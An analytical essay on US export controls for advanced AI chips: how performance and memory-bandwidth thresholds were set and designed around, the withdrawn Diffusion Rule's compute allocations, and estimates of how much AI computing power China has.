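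The preamble also shows signs of haste. In one reply, BIS told a commenter that it was retaining the interconnect parameter, but the new legal text leaves it out. In another, it invited the public to send specific information on what Chinese suppliers could make themselves, and referred readers to question 5 in the rule's request for comments. But question 5 in the chip rule is about the parameters for data-centre chips, which another passage refers to as question 6. BIS may have deleted a question on Chinese capabilities late in drafting without renumbering the references, or it may have meant the reference for the companion rule on manufacturing equipment. Either way, BIS was asking the public for data on Chinese production a year after it had begun to restrict chips partly on the assumption that China couldn't make them.

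### The H20 and the limits of October 2023

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market after these limits came out. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% as many. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the wider notification band begins. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the H20 also needs a density below 3.2 to avoid notification. Its density is 2.9, which is 2,368 divided by its die area of 814 square millimeters.

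The large die makes this possible. The same speed on a die smaller than 740 mm² would have put the density above 3.2. Anyone could work out from the rule that the best uncontrolled chip would use the largest die available and stay just below 2,400. The H20 reaches 98.7% of that figure. BIS had introduced the density measure to catch small, dense chips, but it gave Nvidia a reason to leave much of a large die's potential unused.

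The H20 was barely more advanced than the 2017 V100 in TPP and density, but its memory and interconnect were much faster. Its memory bandwidth was about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the V100. Because BIS had abolished the interconnect test, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which it had been forced to reduce in the H800.

### What the speed measure leaves out

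TPP describes how fast a chip could calculate if data always arrived in time. In practice a chip often waits for data from its memory, and how often depends on the job. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study that models how fast chips generate text, compares hypothetical chips with the same 8-bit speed, equivalent to a TPP of 18,000, but with memory bandwidths of 4,000, 18,000 and 30,000 GB/s. All of them would count as equally fast under the October 2023 rule.

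The difference matters most when a model answers a user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When a chip serves a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 GB/s, so the chip can produce at most 48 tokens per second with this model. The H20 can produce up to 57. The H20 would be about a fifth faster at this job, though its speed as measured by the export rules is 15% of the H100's.

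The advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests. Each request adds about two operations per weight. By this rough calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at nearly 300, so an operator who handles as many requests at once as possible gets far more output from an H100. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip must also keep re-reading a separate record of each one. The H20 was therefore good at answering users quickly but weak at training, where arithmetic dominates and an operator would need almost seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100.

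BIS had written the 2023 rule to restrict training, and by that standard the H20 was tolerable. It became less tolerable as companies used more of their computing power to run models, especially models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, higher memory bandwidth also helps in training. It lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently, and it suits "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of their weights for each token.

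TPP also does not measure how much of a chip's peak speed a user can reach. That depends partly on software, which data sheets do not cover and which may differ widely in quality between two chips with the same TPP. This weakness matters more for comparing American and Chinese chips than for licensing, because BIS is usually comparing one Nvidia chip with another.

### Memory enters the rules

BIS first responded to the memory gap in December 2024 by controlling high-bandwidth memory as a component. The control applied to any stack that supplied more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, supplies 819 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre, so the limit covered all the stacks that mattered. The control hindered Chinese companies that wanted to put such memory beside their own processors. But it exempted memory that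 a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, and the rules for finished AI chips did not change, so the H20 remained legal with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China, as NVIDIA (2025) reported in its quarterly results. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. As in August 2022, officials defined the restricted chips by comparison with a particular product, this time using the two quantities that the published thresholds left out.

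Memory bandwidth entered the published rules for finished chips in January 2026. A chip now qualifies for case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, if it meets both of these conditions:

TPP < 21,000

total memory bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s

In 2022, a chip became free to export if it fell below either of two limits, so Nvidia could cut one specification and keep the other. The 2026 rule also has two limits, but exceeding either is enough to keep the presumption of denial, so a designer gains nothing by slowing the processor and adding memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security also defines bandwidth to prevent another workaround, counting memory chips wherever they are and however the processor reaches them, unless their traffic is already included in the figure for interconnect bandwidth.

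BIS no longer accepts these figures on the seller's word alone. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. The testing laboratory may choose a sample from each batch rather than examine every chip.

### Was the January 2026 line drawn around two chips?

BIS names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. That leaves open whether it started from these products and then found numbers to fit them, or chose a level of capability and noticed afterwards which products fell below it. The manufacturers' data sheets help to decide:

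| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both January 2026 limits? | Inside a tariff window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

The TPP of AMD's MI325X is less than half a per cent below the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 8% below. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. To admit only the H200 and slower chips, BIS could have set limits of 16,000 TPP and 5,000 GB/s. To exclude Nvidia's next generation, it could have set the TPP limit anywhere up to 36,000. It chose the first round thousand above the MI325X's TPP, which suggests that it set the TPP limit to admit AMD's chip.

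The table's last column offers stronger evidence. On 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing rule took effect, President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The text, published as Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), describes the targets as "a very narrow category of semiconductors". How narrow is clear from White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's summary of the technical annex. The tariff applies to chips inside either of two windows:

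- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

Nvidia's H200 falls in one window and AMD's MI325X in the other. Each window excludes an older chip from the same company, the H100 or the MI300X, that has the same speed but slower memory. No general theory of dangerous computing power would produce such boundaries, which identify two products without naming them. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists both products as covered. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses, and importers cannot reclaim the duty when they re-export. The tariff thus falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad, as part of President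 Trump's terms for selling the H200 to China.

Published figures for the H200's TPP differ, and the windows also help to settle which one officials used. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, from a company that installs data-centre hardware, gives about 18,500, while Nvidia's data sheet implies 15,832. Officials almost certainly used the data-sheet figure, because at 18,500 the H200 would fall outside the window evidently written for it.

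Officials almost certainly set the tariff thresholds by working backwards from two products. There is strong evidence that they set the licensing limits the same way, but this is still an inference because BIS has not published its calculation.

### What clear numbers cost

Anyone with a data sheet can apply a public threshold, including a distributor in Dubai or a company that suspects a competitor of cheating, neither of which would see a private letter to Nvidia. A standard such as "roughly equivalent to the A100" is much harder to design around, but companies can't be sure how similar to the A100 a chip can be before it is restricted. The standard also works only if the government can write to every company it needs to reach. In 2022 that meant few companies besides Nvidia and AMD, but sending letters would not work for the hundreds of firms that resell chips or build them into servers.

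CSET notes that contract manufacturers such as TSMC have no technology for calculating a chip's TPP from customers' design files. In 2023, BIS therefore gave them a cruder warning sign. They must investigate further if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion) and high-bandwidth memory.

The drawback of publishing the limits is that companies can design their next products to fit them, and the potential sales explain why they do. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the licence requirement took effect. But a company that designs to a threshold risks losing money if the threshold changes. The licence requirement left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

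BIS could reasonably have expected companies to design chips just below its limits, as any government that sets a limit should. This does no harm if the limit measures what the government cares about. An H20 with slow memory would have been roughly the chip that the 2023 rule was meant to permit. The A800 and H800 showed that the earlier rule should not have required a chip to exceed both of its limits, and the H20 showed that the 2023 rule should also have covered memory bandwidth. These were failures of measurement more than reasons to keep thresholds secret. They are a reason to revise the rules often, and CSET reported in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update them every year.

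In October 2023, BIS also tried to make use of designers' responsiveness to its rules by asking for proposals for chips that physically could not join large clusters. It offered to exempt these chips from the controls if they worked. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data freely among themselves but could communicate outside the group at no more than 1 GB/s. The group could train small and medium-sized models, but linking thousands of such chips to train a very large one would be impractical. This would have brought back interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, with a limit 1/600 of the 2022 one.

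The January 2026 rule deals with new designs more bluntly. According to its summary, the lenient treatment covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. For each product, the total processing performance a seller ships to China also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and so an allowance of zero, which leaves companies little reason to design another H20 to fit under the threshold. The rule also restricts newcomers that aren't trying to evade the controls. An American start-up that launches a chip slower than the H200 next year will face a presumption of denial, while Nvidia and AMD can apply to sell faster ones.

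## How much computing does a leading AI model need, and how did that enter the rules?

The 2022 and 2023 rules set limits for individual chips, but developers train leading models on thousands of chips at once. In January 2025 BIS began to limit quantities as well, through the Diffusion Rule. To choose the limits, officials had to judge how much computing the best models used and how fast that amount would grow. Researchers outside government had worked on both questions for years.

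### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are, roughly, the model's weights. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. The computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token. It then works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

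Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 with weights that anyone can download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies chips, time, peak speed and the share of that peak reached in practice (the utilisation). Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of 38 to 43%. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40%:

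(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The second result is about 16% higher, and Meta's chip hours may include restarts and other work that the first formula ignores. A gap of this size hardly matters for choosing legal thresholds, since regulators have set them a factor of ten apart. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the US threshold in the Diffusion Rule was 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined the EU threshold for the European Commission's research centre.

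When applying the first formula to mixture-of-experts models, analysts should count only the parameters that each token uses. A bigger problem is that many leading developers publish neither parameter nor token counts, so analysts fall back on the hardware method and take its inputs from press reports and guesses. If a report gives the number of chips, but the run could have lasted two to four months at 30 to 50% utilisation, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest.

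### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, more slowly than the 3.4 months OpenAI reported in 2018, and has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

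The largest run in its summary of findings is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Larger runs have probably taken place since then. Extrapolating the trend from Grok 4 would put the largest runs at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026, but this figure doesn't describe any particular model.

Developers have achieved part of this growth by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs has increased by a factor of about 1.4 per year. It expects this to stop because a run longer than roughly nine months is inefficient, since a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that length by about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers will need to add chips faster to keep up the pace. The nine-month limit matters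 to a government that rations chips because it restricts how far a buyer can make up for a small cluster by training for longer.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It sorted countries into three groups.

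Buyers from eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Licence applications for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. The rest of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell in between. BIS classified companies by where their ultimate parent was located as well as where they were located themselves. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner.

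A buyer in the middle group had three main ways to obtain chips. It could order up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence if it bought directly and not through a distributor. It could apply for a licence, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country's total reached 790 million TPP. Or it could apply to become a "validated end user", which required its data centres to meet security standards but gave it a much higher limit of its own.

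The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, and shows how long that many chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | about 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | about 50,000 | 58 days |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | about 100,000 | 29 days |
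| Same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | about 270,000 | 11 days |
| Same, 2027 | 5,064 | about 320,000 | 9 days |

For the country allocation, the sum is:

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 5.1 million seconds ≈ 58 days

Training would take 78 days at 30% utilisation and 47 days at 50%. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times.

BIS wrote that the country allocation would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". That was optimistic in January 2025. In a single cluster, 50,000 H100s would have needed about nine and a half months to match Grok 4's training compute, close to the longest run Epoch AI considers efficient. In practice, a country's chips would have been spread among several owners and delivered over three years, by which time the frontier would have advanced.

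The rule restricted large chip purchases by companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. A country could have more chips than its allocation. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips belonging to approved companies did not count towards the allocation, and several such companies could operate in the same country. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could also double its allocation.

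Large cloud companies from the favoured countries could get a single approval for all their data centres outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the favoured group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS in February 2025, notes that over 50% of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and over 75% in the favoured group. The percentages therefore mostly preserved the existing distribution. Some middle-group buyers gained, because small orders from parts of the Middle East and Central Asia would no longer need the licence that had been required there for every purchase of a controlled chip since 2023.

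### Model weights and the 10²⁶ line

A thief can copy a model's weights and send them abroad in seconds, so restricting chips does not protect a model that already exists. BIS therefore created a control on the weights of "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies based in the favoured countries could still store such weights in most of the world under strict security conditions. Other applicants generally faced a presumption of denial. The rule added no restrictions on using the models over the internet, wherever the customer was.

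BIS gave two reasons for choosing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. First, a lower threshold would achieve little, because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign companies offered comparable ones. Second, government experts agreed that models at that threshold would make dangerous activities significantly easier. No existing model met the threshold at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had already required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations. The rule's preamble cites that order for its definition of model weights, but not for the threshold.

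The control had a floor that could move:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model

The reason was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one were free to download. BIS left open-weight models out of the control, judging that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Users could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations in the formula's second term, whichever was higher.

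The preamble says that closed models less powerful than the best open one will need no licence, but the formula in the legal text compares numbers of operations. Read literally, it raises the threshold only when matching the best open model takes more computing. Suppose an open-weight developer finds a more efficient method and trains the most powerful model with 10²⁵ operations. The threshold stays at 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations still needs a licence even if it performs worse.

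That weakness goes beyond one clause, because a fixed number of operations corresponds to a different level of danger each year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and enforcement can become more than a government can sustain. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass various thresholds by 2030, and its projections depend on assumptions about spending on the largest training run, the number of new models each year and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest.

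### Where BIS got its numbers

The allocations for approved companies are all exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100. Dividing them by that figure gives 40,000 for the first quarter of 2025, then 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The same division gives about 50,000 for the country allocation and 1,700 for the small-order limit. Officials very probably chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them into legal units, although the preamble never mentions the chip.

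It is less clear how BIS chose the round numbers. BIS says it made "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast these would grow over three years. It set the company allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It did not publish the analysis or say what data it used.

The preamble identifies its sources for the dangers of AI more often than its sources for the quantities. It cites the intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 2024, a Homeland Security report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a Commerce Department report on open-weight models, and earlier BIS rules. It names no public dataset and, like the 2023 rule, relies on unnamed open-source reporting for diversion through foreign subsidiaries.

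BIS draws on public research to justify using training compute as a proxy for performance. It cites "empirical evidence compiled by leading AI researchers" and mentions a disagreement over whether to enlarge the model or its training data. This closely matches the published research on scaling laws, in which OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 gave different answers to that question. BIS also says that no open-weight model was "known" to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone could have checked this against Meta's paper or Epoch AI's database, but BIS doesn't say that its staff did. Public research therefore clearly influenced the choice to measure training compute, while its influence on the limits themselves is plausible but undocumented.

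Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, published the best-known outside explanation of the rule on 14 January 2025, the day after BIS released it. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a policy with three aims that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its partners in the lead, managing security risks and letting useful technology spread. The policy pursues all three through compute, which Heim calls a strategic leverage point. BIS similarly argues that better models need more computing, that this computing requires large clusters of chips, and that governments can control the chips. Heim gives more attention to how the framework would put cloud providers from the favoured countries in the lead worldwide.

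The paper came out too late to have influenced the rule, but Heim's earlier work could have. He and Jaime Sevilla, who went on to lead Epoch AI, were co-authors of a widely cited 2022 study of training compute. Officials who wanted estimates of the largest training runs had few other public sources, but there is no record of which sources they used.

### Limits that stay still while the frontier moves

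Harithas at CSIS made the most detailed numerical objection. He calculated that the allocation of 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. He then used Epoch AI's finding that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years to calculate that it would equal about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation.

The allocation was set in TPP, so 22,000 B200s would deliver the same peak arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. But the allocation would shrink relative to the largest training runs. If those runs grow fivefold each year, a country that could match them in early 2025 could manage only a twenty-fifth of their size two years later with the same chips.

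BIS wanted these countries to stay behind the frontier. But it set a flat country allocation for three years, and a gap that widens every year is a different policy from a one-year lag. BIS said it would review allocations annually for the period after 2027, while CSIS recommended annual revisions to reassure buyers that they weren't falling further behind.

The company allocations rose, but apparently not fast enough. If they trailed leading developers' needs by 12 months, the 320,000 H100s allowed at the end of 2027 imply that BIS expected a leading developer to need about that many at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer may not devote a whole data centre to one training run, but it suggests that BIS's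 roadmap would have put approved companies well over a year behind.

Other critics thought parts of the rule were too loose. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, pointed out that a company could set up several shell organisations and order the exempt 1,700 H100s a year for each. They proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 and doubling it annually for three years. They defended the rule's three-group structure and considered 50,000 H100s enough for much of the commercial use in most countries. They wanted a higher limit for India, which would reach its allocation quickly, and wanted the favoured group expanded to include Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU.

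Some countries, such as Malaysia, had a lot at stake. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reported that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The American cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which CSIS expected to exceed the 7% limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favoured dropping that limit because the 25% cap and the security conditions already achieved most of its purpose.

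### Computing for use rather than training

BIS derived its allocations from the clusters that developers need for training. By 2025 developers were also improving results by letting a model reason for longer before answering. The 10²⁶ threshold includes the computing used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not the computing used for this reasoning. Two models on the same side of the threshold could therefore differ greatly in what they can do when given longer to reason.

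The chip limits did restrict such use, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips below BIS's performance threshold, such as the H20, did not count towards the country allocation. A middle-group country that had reached its limit of 50,000 H100s could still have bought as many H20s as Nvidia would sell it and used them to answer users' queries.

Officials had little public data to help them set a separate limit for running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much computing five top developers use for research, training and serving customers, but it was not published until September 2026.

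A week after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1. Rhodium Group found it ironic that a Chinese company had made AI much easier to spread just after Washington tried to control its spread worldwide. A country that can download a strong model has less need to train its own. It still needs chips to run the model for millions of people, so R1 weakened the case for the 10²⁶ threshold more than the case for limiting chips.

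### Would buyers turn to China?

Many critics feared that rationing American chips would send customers to Huawei. CSIS thought this unlikely in the short term and again cited Epoch AI's data, in which only two of the 263 models with known hardware had used Huawei's Ascend chips. This evidence is weaker than it looks because developers disclose their hardware inconsistently. CSIS also had more direct evidence: Huawei's chips were slower than Nvidia's, and China could not make enough of them to supply the world.

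CSIS was more worried about the longer term. It expected countries in the middle group to accept the limits publicly while looking for ways to depend less on Washington, such as building modest chips of their own or adopting Chinese open-weight models. The prediction may have been right, but it was never tested, and compute estimates can't settle it because it is about political resentment.

SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would make up for the sales Nvidia would lose under the Diffusion Rule, because the price of H100s was falling sharply. Demand has since been strong. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 per year since 2024. The rule was not in force when these chips were sold, so the growth shows that SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic about demand, but not how much the rule would have cost Nvidia.

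The AI developer Anthropic argued for keeping the rule, warning that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and had a commercial interest in the outcome, as did Nvidia and Oracle, which opposed the rule.

### After the withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It objected to rationing itself and did not claim that anyone had miscalculated the clusters or chosen the wrong number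 of operations.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had listed deals with individual governments as one alternative, but warned that negotiating dozens of them would overwhelm the Commerce and State departments. Policy moved partly in that direction, and by August 2026 the export regulations listed approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence (CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*). The government also turned to promoting exports, and in October 2025 it asked for comments on a programme to sell American AI abroad (Federal Register, 2025). CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, wrote that the rule had already clearly signalled to other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to computing power.

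The country allocations and the 10²⁶ threshold never came into force, but other parts of the reasoning lasted longer. In August 2026 the regulations still required applicants to add up the TPP of everything they wanted to ship, according to CustomsMobile. The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That rule caps shipments to China at a share of American sales, so the cap grows with the market, and officials can apply it without forecasting how large the next training run will be.

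## How many AI chips does China have?

By the most detailed public counts, the AI chips inside China at the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed equal to that of roughly 1.8 to 1.9 million Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100-equivalents abroad. Together, these made up about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, though the real amount could plausibly be a third lower or two-thirds higher. Sales figures, lists of data centres and customs records each miss different chips.

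### Counting from sales

AMD does not publish how many AI chips it sells. It has disclosed that these chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI gets from such a figure to a number of chips:

number sold = revenue from AI chips × one model's share of that revenue ÷ that model's average price

Press and analyst reports put the price of AMD's MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from that model, AMD would have sold 330,000 to 500,000 of them. But AMD sold several models and did not disclose the mix, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks each uncertain input at random from a plausible range and repeats the calculation many times to give a spread of results.

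Epoch AI estimates the number of chips differently for each company. Nvidia has disclosed the most about its sales. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides an estimate of Google's spending by a modelled price per chip. Epoch AI's figure for Amazon starts from two very large data centres that run on Amazon's own chips, and its figure for Huawei combines other analysts' estimates.

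The chips in this dataset totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI launched it in early 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. By that spring, the dataset's total for chips sold through the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among their buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. In April 2026 it calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)). Google owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or any that Chinese companies rented abroad.

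Epoch AI revised this dataset twice within the month. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it had been counting some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, nearly as many as the dataset then attributed to China. The estimate of China's stock was unaffected, but China's share of the total looked smaller than it was. On 30 April Epoch AI also added smuggled chips, which it had just estimated at 660,000 H100-equivalents. That raised its estimate of China's stock from about 1.2 million to about 1.9 million.

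### Counting known clusters

A list of data centres can supply details that sales figures lack, such as where the chips are, who runs them and how many work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a list of about 500 large systems. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' combined performance and China had 15%.

Those percentages describe only the systems on the list, which covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing. China's true share could be higher if Chinese operators publicise fewer of their systems than American ones do, or lower if the list happened to include an unusually large part of what China has. Plans for new Chinese clusters are so poorly documented that the Federal Reserve staff who used this data left China out of their chart of future expansion.

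This evidence is more useful for comparing individual sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, or the equivalent of roughly 105,000 H100s. This comparison doesn't give a national total, but it suggests how far China is from matching the largest American sites.

### Counting at customs

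Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Exporting them from the island therefore leaves a customs record, as noted in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on Epoch AI's latest dataset.

Epoch AI launched that dataset, the AI Chip Imports explorer, on 27 October 2026. By its count, which includes Chinese-made chips, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Epoch AI). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

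Importing and exporting countries each record a shipment, so analysts can check one country's customs data against the other's without relying on what companies choose to tell investors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices can also disagree in good faith about where a shipment came from.

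Customs records still miss any server that someone hides from the authorities on its way into China.

### ChinaTalk's count, step by step

In spring 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to add up the computing power Chinese companies get through every route. His *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts with legal imports, for which the main source is Epoch AI's sales data.

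Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, when the first rule stopped the sales. Over the next year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. They bought almost 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but these equal only 224,000 H100s because each has 15% of an H100's peak speed. Smaller purchases from AMD bring legal imports to about 463,000 H100-equivalents. The number of A100s is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and did not say how many went to China, whereas it designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese buyers.

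Chinese companies also design their own chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 650,000 of its 910C, together equivalent to 701,000 H100s. Nine smaller designers add another 204,000 H100-equivalents. The largest of these is Alibaba's T-Head, with 470,000 chips equivalent to 70,500 H100s.

Smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk estimates by extending a CNAS simulation, add 452,000 H100-equivalents. Rented chips add just over a million.

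| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide for a 90% interval. The four lower ends add up to 1.75 million and the four upper ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have obtained the range by adding them. But the four components are unlikely to all be far too high or all far too low. If their errors were independent, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The errors are partly shared, because several components use the same data and the same conversion into H100s, so the correct interval is wider than that but narrower than ChinaTalk's. Zakaria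 expressed confidence only that the result was right to within a factor of ten.

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, worked from demand, estimating how much computing China would need to train and run its models. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later put the two results at 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but estimates with errors this large can be close by chance.

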